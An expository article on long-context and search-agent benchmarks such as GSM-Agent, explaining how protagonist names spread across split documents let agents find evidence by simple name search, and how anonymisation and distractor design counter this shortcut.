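# Entity-Name Search as a Shortcut in Long-Context LLM Benchmarks, and Anonymisation as a Countermeasure

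## Documents, context windows and search tools

A long-context benchmark tests how well a language model works with large amounts of text. Some benchmarks do this by scattering the facts of a simple problem over many documents. In one school exercise, Natalia sells clips to 48 of her friends in April and half as many in May, and the student must work out how many she sold in all. The answer is 48 + 24 = 72. A benchmark could give the model only the question, then put the April figure in one document and the fact that May's sales were half of April's in another, among thousands of documents about other people and other purchases. The arithmetic is as easy as before, but the model must now work out which facts it lacks and find both.

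A premise is a fact needed to solve a problem. The protagonist is the person the problem is about, here Natalia, and distractors are documents that the question does not need. If both of the needed documents contain Natalia's name, a model can find them by searching for "Natalia", without using any information about months or sales. Some benchmark makers have tried to prevent this by anonymisation, which means removing the name from a document's text and usually replacing it with a role or pronoun.

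The clips exercise comes from GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school word problems from 2021. *EffGen* (2026), which uses the exercise as a sample problem, says that GSM8K problems take two to eight steps of arithmetic. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned such problems into a search task with 7,323 questions and a shared collection of 32,315 documents.

### Everything in the prompt, or a collection to search

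Language models process text in tokens, which can be single characters, pieces of words, whole words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that one token of English is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word. By this rule, a typical GSM8K problem of 87 tokens is about 65 words long.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to "working memory", as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. The model's response also counts towards the limit. Windows have become very large. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation for a model released in September 2026, lists one million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. According to Anthropic's *How context affects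 Claude's performance and cost*, a million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

With a window of that size, the simplest way to give a model long material is to put all of it in the prompt. The model then has nothing to fetch, and the hard part is picking out and combining the right passages. But accuracy falls as the window fills, which Anthropic and others call context rot, and some collections do not fit at all. The documents in GSM-Agent would total more than three million tokens even if each were only 100 tokens long.

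The other way is to keep the collection outside the prompt and give the model a search tool. The model then reads only what its queries return, so any document they miss cannot contribute to the answer.

When everything is in the prompt, a shared name can help a model pick out relevant passages, but when the model has to search, the name can determine which passages it reads at all. Results from one setup are therefore weak evidence about the other. In GSM-Agent's headline comparison, Zhu and colleagues report that GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, was about 33 percentage points less accurate when it had to search than when its prompt contained the question and only the documents it needed (an oracle setting). This gap measures the effect of having to find the evidence, but does not measure how GPT-5 would have performed with thousands of documents in one prompt.

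### Agents and harnesses

An agent is a model that plans, uses tools and revises its ideas based on the results. In a fixed retrieval pipeline, software matches the user's question against a collection once and pastes the best results into the prompt. An agent instead chooses its own queries, reads the results and judges whether it needs to search again. GSM-Agent sets out to test how well a model makes these choices.

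A harness is the software around the model. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as writing the prompt, running the model's tool calls, returning the results and controlling whether the loop continues. Some harnesses are custom-built, while others, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, come from the model's developer and let the model run shell commands.

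A benchmark score for an agent reflects both the model and its harness, and the harness can affect the score as much as the model does. Sen and colleagues gave agents 116 questions about long conversation histories. With the same search method, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.1% correctly in a custom harness called Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. Chronos also gave its models instructions fitted to the type of question and an opening batch of 15 search results, which may explain part of the difference. Stronger evidence comes from GPT-5.4 in Codex, which scored 93.1% when search results went straight into its context window and 55.2% when the harness wrote them to a file that the model had to open.

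### How search tools find documents

Lexical search matches exact words or character patterns. The command-line program grep returns every line that contains a given string, and BM25, a standard ranking formula, scores documents by how often they contain the words of the query, with more weight for rare words. *Example: a lexical search for "Natalia" finds a document that begins "Natalia's April sales" and misses one that calls her only "the seller".*

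Dense retrieval works on meaning. A separate model turns each document, and later the query, into a long list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The tool then ranks documents by how close their numbers are to the query's. *Example: a dense search for "goods sold in spring" can find a document about clips and April although the two share hardly a word.*

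In the tests by Sen and colleagues, grep beat dense retrieval for every pairing of model and harness when results went directly into the context window, by 1.7 to 23.3 percentage points. When results went to files, dense retrieval did better in five of the ten pairings. GSM-Agent uses dense retrieval, so searching for a name there may not work as it would with grep.

Search tools usually return the *k* documents that rank highest for a query, called the top *k* results. GSM-Agent's tool returns five at a time. The agent can ask for the next page up to 19 times, so it can see at most 100 documents per query, and it can then try another query.

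Two measures describe how good a set of results is:

- Recall = needed documents among the results ÷ all needed documents in the collection
- Precision = needed documents among the results ÷ all documents among the results

Suppose a search on Natalia's question returns five documents, including both of the needed ones. Recall is 2/2, or 100%, and precision is 2/5, or 40%. If the agent pages on to 100 results, recall stays at 100% but precision drops to 2%, and the model has to read through 98 irrelevant documents. If the five results include the May document without the April one, recall is 50%, but the model cannot work out the total, because "half as many as in April" depends on the April figure. On problems with scattered premises, the model often gives no answer or guesses when recall is below 100%.

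### From needles to scattered facts

The best-known long-context test is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester hides one sentence (the needle) in a long stretch of unrelated text (the haystack) and asks a question that the sentence answers. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reproduces the classic needle, which states that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. The tester then asks the model for the best thing to do in San Francisco. Testers repeat this with haystacks of different lengths and the needle at different depths, and record where the model fails.

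Models soon did well on the needle test, and Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *NeedleBench* that many reach near-perfect scores, which do not guarantee reasoning or comprehension. One reason is that the answer sits in one small stretch of text, so a model that has found it can ignore everything else. Jain and Velingker (2026) call this locality in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*. Another reason is that the San Francisco question repeats most of the words of its needle, so a model can match the two with little grasp of either. A later test, NoLiMa, removes that overlap, as *VTCBench* (2025) explains, so the model has to infer the connection between question and needle.

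Benchmark makers also increased the number of facts needed to answer a question. Li and colleagues hide between two and five related facts in filler text and ask questions that depend on all of them. Another of their tasks has no filler. Every sentence states a family relationship, and the model must trace a line of descent through as many as 512 of them. In multi-hop questions, the model needs the first fact to know what to look for next. Some problems also spread their premises across separate documents, which is closer to ordinary research, where no single page holds the answer.

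Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* that length alone is a poor guide to difficulty. They distinguish diffusion, which is how hard the necessary information is to find, from scope, which is how much of it there is. They illustrate the distinction with tasks based on the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population is low on both, like needle tests, because one easily found snippet answers it. Counting the article's syllables has large scope but low diffusion, because it requires the whole text but none of it is hard to find. Asking whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy raises diffusion somewhat, because the answer depends on two separate passages. Asking what makes the city prominent on the world stage is high on both.

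The position paper that draws this distinction offers no way to measure either quantity, but experiments support its underlying point about length. Jain and Velingker gave models lists of random words about 128,000 tokens long and asked for either any one run of words that met certain conditions or all such runs. Each list held only one such run, so the correct answer was the same in both cases, but most models were considerably less accurate when asked for all of them.

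Natalia's problem needs only two facts, so its scope is small wherever they appear. Putting them in separate documents among thousands is an attempt to raise diffusion, or how hard they are to find. According to Goldman and colleagues, information is harder to find when it is more obscured, when more irrelevant text surrounds it, and when there are fewer clues to its location. A large collection supplies the irrelevant text, but if the protagonist's name appears in every needed document, searching for it leads straight to the evidence and can cancel much of the difficulty that scattering the facts was meant to add.

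### Shortcuts and validity

A shortcut is a way to reach correct answers without the ability a test is meant to measure. Shortcuts matter because they affect validity, which is how well a score supports a claim based on it. Validity depends on the claim as well as the test. Suppose an agent answers 70% of questions like Natalia's by searching for names. That score is good evidence that the agent can find documents about a named person and do simple sums with their contents, but poor evidence that it can work out what information it is missing.

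Several shortcuts threaten benchmarks of this kind, and discussions often run them together although they call for different remedies.

A model may answer from memorised knowledge. The clips problem has been public for years, and a model trained on it may produce 72 without opening a document. Li and colleagues have the same concern about benchmarks built on real-world texts, and they use invented facts, such as a legendary shard hidden on an imaginary island. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes a stricter version in which the needle is a passphrase of five random characters, newly generated for each trial so that no training text can contain the answer.

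Another shortcut is to guess from the answer options. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores 25% on average, and a model that can rule out implausible options will do better without reading the source. Tests with free-form answers largely avoid this problem. GSM-Agent, for example, requires a number.

The third is finding evidence by a surface cue, a feature of the text that happens to mark the needed documents but is unrelated to why the question needs them. In name search, for example, the agent looks for evidence by the protagonist's name alone and does not reason about which facts are missing. Zhu and colleagues call this "cheating" in quotation marks, which is fair because the agent breaks no rule. It retrieves real documents, reads them and calculates correctly from their contents, skipping only the reasoning that the benchmark exists to test.

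Name search is harder to detect than memory or guessing. A tester can detect memory and guessing by withholding the documents and counting how many answers are still correct. This check can't detect name search, because an agent that relies on names and an agent that reasons its way to the evidence both fail without the documents.

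## How splitting a problem into documents puts the name in every one

The protagonist's name gets into the documents through a series of sensible decisions. GSM-Agent shows these decisions in unusual detail because Zhu and colleagues published their instructions to the language model that did the rewriting (by default Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024). The process turns a short GSM8K problem into a question for the agent and a set of documents that contain the facts.

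All the documents go into a single collection, so the evidence for one problem serves as distractors for every other. This is a good way to avoid filler that makes the evidence easy to spot. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*, measured how much such filler can raise scores. They hid fictional biographies either among other biographies or in essays by the programmer Paul Graham, put everything in the prompt, and tested a Qwen2.5 model built for long contexts. The model scored 7.9% lower among other biographies than in the essays on simple retrieval, and as much as 88.9% lower on harder tasks.

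But because the collection is shared, a GSM-Agent question must include enough detail to distinguish its facts from those of thousands of other problems. The original GSM8K questions didn't need this detail because each came with its own facts.

### Finding or inventing a protagonist

The model first identifies the protagonist of each problem. It looks for one proper name and chooses the central character over friends, so for the clips problem it returns only Natalia. If two people matter equally, as when Alice and Bob paint a fence together, it lists both.

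Some exercises have no named character. One of Zhu and colleagues' examples is a bookshelf with 20 books at the top and 40 at the bottom. On its own, a question about how many books are on the shelf could refer to any shelf in the collection. The model therefore adds names from lists of first names and surnames. A farmer might become Marcus, while a business or an object gets an owner, so a bakery becomes Elena's bakery. The added names make the question clear, but they also make name search possible on problems that originally had no names.

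### Namesakes and dates

Different problems can have characters with the same name. In one, Alice might spend $5 on ice cream, and in another, $20 on a book. Once both facts are in the same collection, the question "How much did Alice spend in total?" could refer to either Alice.

Zhu and colleagues solve this with dates. They draw a graph in which each problem is a point and a line joins any two problems that share a protagonist's name. They then colour the graph so that no two joined points have the same colour. Each colour stands for a year and month, such as September 1990.

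*Example: suppose the collection holds only the three problems below, with two documents for each.*

| Problem | Facts | Protagonists | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice pays $5 for ice cream and $3 for juice | Alice | May 1990 |
| 2 | Alice pays $20 for a book and Bob pays $12 for another | Alice, Bob | June 1990 |
| 3 | Bob buys three pens at $2 each | Bob | May 1990 |

Problems 1 and 2 share Alice, and problems 2 and 3 share Bob, so each pair needs different months. Problems 1 and 3 have nobody in common and can both use May, so two months are enough for all three. The question for problem 1 becomes "How much did Alice spend in total in May 1990?", and the answer is $8.

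In this small collection, Alice's name matches three of the six documents, including one about the book in problem 2. The date matches four, including two about Bob's pens. Name and date together match only the two documents needed to answer the question.

The same holds for larger collections. Any two problems with the same protagonist are neighbours in the graph, so they never share a month. A protagonist's name and a month therefore match only one problem. If 60 problems feature an Alice, they need 60 different months, or five years' worth, but problems about other people can reuse those months.

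Dates make the question unambiguous, but they also make the search key more precise. Every document in the collection exists to supply a fact for some problem, so unlike a real person's files, the collection has no records of Alice's May 1990 purchases that the question doesn't need. An agent that found every document with her name and that month would have all the evidence and almost nothing else.

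"Almost" is necessary because the graph covers only protagonists. If Alice is a minor character in a problem about Natalia, that problem can have the same month as one of Alice's own. Invented full names may cause similar overlaps, since a search for "Alice" could also match an Alice Smith. The question includes the date only when the protagonist has a namesake, and otherwise identifies the problem by name alone.

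### Splitting the problem into facts and a question

The next step is to separate the question from the premises. Zhu and colleagues instruct the model to break each problem into the smallest facts that make sense alone and to replace pronouns with names. They give "She then sold half as many in May" as an example of a mistake. The correct version, "Natalia sold half as many clips in May as she did in April," restores the name and states both sides of the comparison.

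In a normal paragraph, a name usually appears once or twice, and pronouns replace it elsewhere. When the paragraph is split, each piece needs to include the name. For the pens in problem 3, a textbook would say that Bob bought three pens and that they cost $2 each. As separate premises, these become "Bob bought three pens" and "Each of the pens Bob bought cost $2."

The instructions for the question pull in two directions. It must name the protagonist and say what the agent has to find, but it should leave out some of the context so that the agent has to explore. Zhu and colleagues compare three versions of the clips question:

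- "How many clips were sold?" is too vague, because it does not say whose sales to count.
- "How many clips did Natalia sell altogether in April and May?" gives too much away.
- "How many clips did Natalia sell altogether?" is right.

Leaving the months out of the question is a reasonable way to make the agent think. If the question mentioned April and May, the agent could search for each month without working out that the sales took place over time. But leaving them out also removes search terms related to the content of the missing facts, while the name has to stay. "Clips" is still a useful search term here, so the name is not the only clue.

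Other questions give an agent fewer clues about what to search for. One GSM-Agent question is "How much more did Kelly pay than Becky in May 1990?" Its six documents are about apples, and their identifiers describe a purchase log, an order slip, two price labels and two records of discounts. The question mentions neither apples nor discounts. An agent can guess that a payment involves prices and quantities, but the only specific terms it has at the start are two names and a month. Three of the documents concern Kelly and three concern Becky, so the two names together cover all the evidence.

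### Writing the documents

The model then turns each premise into a document. Given the whole problem, it first plans a story that connects the premises, so that the documents do not contradict each other. It then writes the documents one at a time, each in a format that suits its fact. For Natalia's sales, Zhu and colleagues suggest a chat with her father about April and a diary entry about May. If a story covers several months, the documents can describe past events, so a single assigned date can work for both the April and May sales.

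Each document in GSM-Agent has a text, an identifier and metadata, which is kept outside the text and gives the document's type, its date and the people involved. The metadata always includes the date, but the text may not, and the search tool compares queries only with the text. A query containing "May 1990" therefore can't match the date of a document that gives it only in the metadata. The name is often more dependable than the date for finding documents, though the agent can still use the date to check a document once it has found it.

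The text of a document may not contain the name, because the instructions require it in every premise and in the metadata but do not explicitly require it in the finished document. In the sample chat, Natalia writes in the first person, and her name appears only as the label in front of her message. A sample document about May contains the words "half as many clips as I did in April" and no name. Diaries, notes and messages can omit the name in this way even when no one is trying to remove it. Zhu and colleagues do not report how many documents had the protagonist's name in their text before anonymisation, so it is unclear how close the original collection came to having the name in every one.

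Another check looks for documents that reveal too much. A May document might say that Natalia sold 24 clips, "half of April's 48". It would then contain both facts and most of the calculation, so the agent would not need to find the April document. The model compares each document with the premise it should cover and the premises it should not, and rewrites it if it reveals any of the latter. In this case, it removes both numbers and keeps the comparison with April.

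This check is important if the benchmark is to require several pieces of evidence. It also leaves documents from the same problem with less content in common, so a query about one fact is less likely to bring up the others. Zhu and colleagues sorted all the documents into 250 clusters by embedding similarity and found that the evidence for an average problem spanned 2.89 clusters. Kelly and Becky's six documents fall into four clusters. A search on one topic may therefore miss part of the evidence, but the protagonist's name can connect an order slip to a price label in a different cluster.

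### The solvability filter and the finished collection

With so much automatic rewriting, the model may drop a number, misstate a comparison or leave out an assumption that the original exercise made clear. Zhu and colleagues therefore tested the problems after anonymising some of the documents. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet each question with its own documents and kept only the problems it answered correctly.

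The problems that passed make up the full benchmark. They have between one and 14 documents each, with a mean of 4.41 and a median of four. For a problem with one document, the agent has to find that document but doesn't have to combine facts from several. For a problem with four documents, the full collection contains 32,311 distractors. Two smaller versions of the benchmark have a quarter and a sixteenth of the problems, and their collections contain only the documents for those problems.

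A correct answer in this oracle setting is good evidence that the facts are complete and that an ordinary model can do the arithmetic. If a stronger agent later fails on one of these problems, the most likely reason is that it did not find the evidence or stopped looking too soon.

However, the filter can't show that a question identifies its documents within the collection, because the model is given only that problem's documents. Two problems with the same question and different answers could both pass. The filter also can't show that finding the documents takes reasoning. A problem whose evidence can all be found with one search on the protagonist's name passes as easily as one that requires the agent to work out each missing fact.

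### Why facts that stand alone need an identifier

Making a fact self-contained conflicts with keeping the name out of it. Suppose the May document said only that "she" sold half as many clips as in April. An agent that found it among 32,315 documents could not be sure that "she" was Natalia, even if the arithmetic worked out. Adding the name makes the document usable as evidence, but also lets an agent find it without thinking about May.

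Any identifier can serve as a shortcut if it appears in searchable text in both the question and every needed document. An agent could search for an order number or a street address as easily as a personal name. To avoid this, a benchmark maker has to put the identifier somewhere the search tool does not cover, or write the problem so that some documents are connected to the question only through other documents.

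Pronouns can work if the name is close by. LongBioBench, the collection of fictional biographies by Yang and colleagues, includes both arrangements. It puts all its biographies in the prompt, about 1,250 in the longest version. Each person has a unique full name made from lists of 100 first, 100 middle and 100 last names, which allow a million combinations, so dates aren't needed to tell people apart.

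In the standard version, every sentence repeats the full name, as in "The hobby of Andrew Xavier Jimenez is radio-controlled model collecting." Searching for the name in the question therefore finds the sentence with the answer. In the pronoun version, each person introduces themselves at the start of their biography and then uses "I". The name still identifies the right biography, but the model has to connect it to a later sentence such as "I was born on 1993-06-26." The model can make that connection because the sentences of a biography stay together. If a benchmark maker put them in separate documents, as GSM-Agent does with premises, the sentence would not show whose birth date it gives.

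### When one name does not mark all the facts

LongBioBench also has multi-hop questions, in which the name in the question leads to only part of the evidence. A question might ask where one person was born, when that person's biography says only that it was the same place as someone else. The other person's biography gives the town. A search for the first name would find the first biography but could miss the second. Name search still helps at each step, but the model would have to identify the second name and search for that too.

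Another LongBioBench task asks for two people whose ages differ by a given number of years, without naming anyone in the question. No model that Yang and colleagues tested got more than 30% right with 128,000 tokens of biographies. But choosing which ages to compare is difficult in itself, and even strong models did poorly with 2,000 tokens, or about 13 biographies, so the low scores shouldn't be attributed to the missing names alone.

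*GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also known as GSM-Infinite, generates new arithmetic problems rather than splitting existing ones. Its software starts from a computation graph, in which each point is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The software picks a quantity to ask about, traces back what it depends on and turns the graph into sentences, all of which go in the prompt. The templates use places such as zoos and schools rather than people's names, but a place can be just as useful as a search key.

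One of the published examples asks how many adult animals live in Bundle Ranch. It has four statements:

- Bundle Ranch has three eagles.
- It has twice as many owls as eagles.
- The number of eagles in Hamilton Farm depends on the animals in Bundle Ranch.
- The number of owls in Hamilton Farm depends on the owls in Bundle Ranch.

The answer is 3 + 6 = 9, and only the first two statements are needed, but all four mention Bundle Ranch. If they were separate documents, a search for that name would return both needed facts and both distractors, giving 100% recall and 50% precision. A model would still have to work out which facts matter.

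Zhou and colleagues create this overlap deliberately by adding distractor quantities that depend on the ones in the real problem. The real quantities do not depend on the added ones, so the distractors cannot change the answer, but they mention the same places and animals as the sentences needed to solve the problem. By contrast, GSM-Agent's dates separate a protagonist's documents from everyone else's.

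To test the distractors, Zhou and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 70B reading a whole prompt of about 8,000 tokens with a system that first retrieved the passages most similar to the question. The retrieval system did better when the filler consisted of generic sentences or invented commentary, but it could not separate the needed statements from distractors built from the graph. The system searched with embeddings rather than exact name matches, but the result is good evidence that distractors about the same things as the question are harder to filter out.

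A more difficult example from the same benchmark also breaks the link between the name and the evidence. It asks for the average number of young per eagle in Bundle Ranch and has 12 statements, of which three are needed:

- The average for eagles in Bundle Ranch is 3 more than the average for parrots there.
- The average for parrots in Bundle Ranch equals the number of adult animals in Hamilton Farm.
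- Hamilton Farm has three adult eagles.

No other animals live in Hamilton Farm, so the answer is 3 + 3 = 6. Nine of the 12 statements mention Bundle Ranch, but the one about Hamilton Farm's eagles does not. If each statement were a document, a search for "Bundle Ranch" would find two of the three needed facts along with seven distractors, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 22%. To find the third fact, an agent would have to read the statement about parrots and realise that it needs to know about Hamilton Farm.

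## How a search on the name finds the evidence, and where it fails

Name search takes almost no understanding of the problem. For a question such as "How much did Alice spend in total in May 1990?", the procedure is:

1. Take the protagonist's name from the question, along with the date if there is one.
2. Search for the name and nothing else.
3. Page through the results until the name stops appearing.
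4. Discard documents whose date or people do not match the question.
5. Calculate the answer from the documents that remain.

A short program could do the first four steps. An agent that follows them never has to decide which facts are missing, or whether a receipt, a diary or a price list might record them. It also doesn't have to judge when it has enough evidence, because it stops when it runs out of documents about Alice.

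The agent still has to combine the facts. In the problem about Kelly and Becky, whose six documents cover apples, prices and discounts, it would have to work out what each of them paid and then subtract. But having the documents makes even this easier to plan, because an agent that has just read a discount record doesn't need to think of discounts on its own.

### Rare names and common names

How well the procedure works depends on how many other documents contain the same name. *Example: suppose a collection the size of GSM-Agent's has the protagonist's name in the text of every document. Ottilie appears in one problem, which has four documents. Alice appears in 60 problems with four documents each, or 240 in all, and the question needs four of them.*

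| | Ottilie | Alice, all results | Alice, first 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents returned | 4 | 240 | 100 |
| Needed documents among them | 4 | 4 | 1.7 on average |
| Recall | 100% | 100% | 42% on average |
| Precision | 100% | 1.7% | 1.7% on average |

The last column assumes that the tool stops after 100 results, as GSM-Agent's does, and that it puts the documents about different Alices in random order. All four needed documents would then appear in the first 100 results only about 3% of the time.

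The agent can partly solve this problem by using the date in the metadata to reject an Alice from the wrong month. This removes namesakes the search has returned, but it doesn't retrieve a needed document ranked 150th. To find that, the agent would have to add something to the query, such as "ice cream", and would then be reasoning about the content again.

### Why a rare name dominates a lexical search

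BM25 favours rare words by giving each word in the query a weight known as its inverse document frequency, or IDF. The usual formula is:

IDF = ln((N − n + 0.5) ÷ (n + 0.5))

N is the number of documents in the collection, n is the number that contain the word, and ln is the natural logarithm. With 32,315 documents and some invented word counts, the weights would be:

| Word | Documents containing it | Weight |
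|---|---|---|
| Ottilie | 4 | 8.9 |
| Alice | 240 | 4.9 |
| spend | 2,000 | 2.7 |
| much | 8,000 | 1.1 |

BM25 multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how often the word occurs in the document. With common settings, this factor is 1 for a single occurrence in a document of average length, and it never exceeds 2.2. A document of that length that mentions Ottilie once therefore scores at least 8.9, while a document that never names her cannot score more than 8.4, however often it repeats "spend" and "much".

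An agent can in effect search by name even when it enters the whole question. If it enters "How much did Ottilie spend?", the rare name pushes Ottilie's documents to the top. A common name like Alice has a weaker effect, so a document about someone else's spending can outrank one of Alice's.

### Names in dense retrieval

A name affects the ranking only by changing the embedding, because dense retrieval has no list of the documents that contain a word and no fixed weight for rare words. Research findings on the size of this effect seem at first to conflict.

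*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) showed that dense retrieval handled names poorly. The researchers turned facts about people, places and organisations into simple questions, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", and searched Wikipedia for the answers. BM25 put a suitable passage in its top 20 for 72.0% of questions, compared with 49.7% for the dense retriever DPR. For questions about birthplaces, the figures were 75.3% and 25.4%. DPR did well on the most famous names but much worse on rare ones, while rarity affected BM25 less.

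Unfamiliar names were only part of the problem. When Sciavolino and colleagues trained DPR on birthplace questions about other people, its score on that type of question rose to 73.9%, close to BM25's. Another remedy, described in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021), is to train a dense retriever to imitate a lexical one. Combined with DPR, this retriever found a suitable passage for 73.6% of the questions, slightly more than BM25. Embeddings can therefore represent rare names, but ordinary training may not teach a model to do so. The weakness has lasted, at least in smaller retrievers. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) still reports large gains on the same questions from supplying extra knowledge about the named people and things.

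Other research found that names had too much influence. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) used 14 embedding models to compare short stories. In one story, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. A second story describes the same events in different words and names the character Jelani. In a third, Alejandro tracks the injured bird and eats it. All but one of the models rated the two Alejandro stories as more alike than the two in which the bird is fed.

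They then wrote ten sets of three texts, each with an original, one with the same meaning but different names, and one with the same names but a different meaning. The models included the three that Zhu and colleagues tried in GSM-Agent. The table shows how often a pair with the same meaning scored higher than a pair with the same names. Chance would be 50%.

| Embedding model | With the names | With the names removed |
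|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 21% | 100% |
| text-embedding-3-small | 12% | 100% |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 9% | 99% |

The models usually gave a shared name more weight than shared meaning, even though they could recognise the meaning almost perfectly once the names were removed.

These findings are compatible, because an embedding can register that two texts concern an Alejandro without being precise enough to single out a rare full name. DPR had to find one obscure person among millions of passages, while Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested only whether a shared name makes two short texts look alike. GSM-Agent's protagonists have names like Kelly and Alice, so Manchanda and Shivaswamy's result is probably the better guide to how its search tool behaves. But they used only ten sets of texts, and they compared stories with each other, whereas an agent's search compares a short query with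 a document.

Dense name search also has no clear stopping point. A lexical search for "Ottilie" stops after four documents, but a dense search fills every page with the next closest texts, whether or not they contain her name. The agent has to notice when the results are about other people.

Dense retrievers can even favour names that are not in the query. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) tested eight dense retrievers on factual questions and found that they favoured passages naming the answer the underlying language model predicted. The preference was greater when the model predicted the answer more strongly, and it tended to persist even when the passage stated a different relationship from the one in the question. This could affect benchmarks about real people and places, but it should matter much less for invented shoppers, about whom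 the model has no prior predictions.

For scattered premises, the greater difficulty is finding every document. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) searched 609 news articles for the facts behind 2,255 questions, each of which needed two to four facts. They searched once per question, using text-embedding-3-large, GSM-Agent's default embedding model. The top ten results contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but every needed fact for only 19%. The top 100 results contained every needed fact for 71%. An agent that searches once and reads one page of results will therefore often find something relevant but not enough to answer the question.

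### Names inside a context window

When the whole source is in the prompt, a name in the question can lead the model to the same name in the source. This happens through attention, which determines how much each token draws on the tokens before it and is good at picking up repetition.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removed the words shared by the question and the needle from the needle test. One of its needles, hidden among snippets from books, is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House." The question is "Which character has been to Dresden?", and the answer is Yuki because the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version asks who has been to the state of Saxony, which also requires knowing that Dresden is in Saxony.

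NoLiMa tested 12 models, with 7,540 trials at each length. Most did well on short texts, but at 32,000 tokens ten of them scored about half their short-text score or less. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 97.3% to 42.7%.

The answer to each of these questions is a name, such as "Yuki", that does not appear in the question, so the model has no name to search for. The scores therefore don't measure name search, but how much harder it is to find a passage in a long prompt when it shares no words with the question.

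Another of their experiments comes closer to name search. Modarressi and colleagues kept the same questions but listed four characters as possible answers, all of whom appeared somewhere in the text. Llama 3.3 70B's scores at 32,000 tokens rose sharply:

| Question | No names in the question | Four names in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Dresden type (one step) | 56.2% | 93.1% |
| Saxony type (two steps) | 25.9% | 87.2% |

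Some of the gain could come from guessing. If the model had guessed at random whenever it would otherwise have failed, its score on the two-step questions would have risen to about 44%. The actual score was almost twice that, which is good evidence that the names helped the model find the right passage. With four names to look up, it could check a few sentences about those characters and ignore most of the text.

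All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones vary widely. Banerjee and colleagues adapted a few of the NoLiMa sentences to texts of up to a million characters and asked models to cite the lines they relied on. In one version, the models had to identify who could not eat brandade, using one line that described a character as vegan and another that explained that brandade is a fish dish. On questions of this kind, Gemini 3 Flash cited the line about the character 99.5% of the time, GPT-5 95.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 64.6%. These rates measure citations rather than correct answers, and the extra line makes the connection easier. Still, the best of the newer models could find a passage that shared no important words with the question in much longer texts than Modarressi and colleagues had used.

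Small models still struggle with the original type of question. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B's score fell from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 36.7% to 17.2%.

Repeated words can also mislead. When Modarressi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence containing the key word from the question, the longest text on which GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-text score fell from 8,000 tokens to 1,000. *UNREAL* (2026) reports that on NoLiMa, distractors retrieved by a search for similarity to the question did more harm than random ones. Namesakes may cause similar trouble, since a question about one Alice would match every Alice in the prompt, but neither experiment tested this.

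### GSM-Agent's scores

Zhu and colleagues tested models that were current in 2025. They ran each on samples of 100 problems from the full benchmark, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. They had already removed names from the text of a random 30% of the documents, so name search was partly blocked in these tests. The search-complete rate is the share of problems for which the agent found every needed document.

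| Model | Accuracy | Search-complete rate | Tool calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.46% | 53% | 13.3 |
| GPT-5 | 66.78% | 52% | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.00% | 42% | 7.4 |
| Grok-4 | 53.00% | 42% | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.33% | 25% | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 22.67% | 22% | 1.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.54% | 9% | 2.1 |

Even the best two models found all the evidence only about half the time, though they answered correctly more often than that. In at least 15% of problems, o3 must have reached the correct answer without finding every document. It may have inferred the missing fact, guessed, or remembered the original exercise, and the published scores do not show which.

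Models that searched more did better, but making a model search more did not always help. When Zhu and colleagues told Kimi K2 to continue whenever it tried to stop, its tool calls rose from 5.4 to 24.8 per problem and its search-complete rate from 24% to 44%, but its accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%. Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose far more, from 19% to 46%, when they gave it a second search tool and told it to use that tool to return to earlier queries. A tool for exploring new queries raised its accuracy to 42%. Both tools worked exactly like the ordinary search tool, so some models had apparently been stopping before they had searched much.

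#### Smaller collections

Zhu and colleagues also ran the models on quarter-size and sixteenth-size versions of the benchmark. Accuracy generally rose as the collection shrank. Grok-4 went from 53% to 61% to 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 25% to 35% to 54%. The rise was less uniform than Zhu and colleagues describe. o3 went from 68% to 81% to 80%, and Llama 4 Maverick from 20% to 17% to 22%. But o3's search-complete rate rose at each step, from 53% to 62% to 75%.

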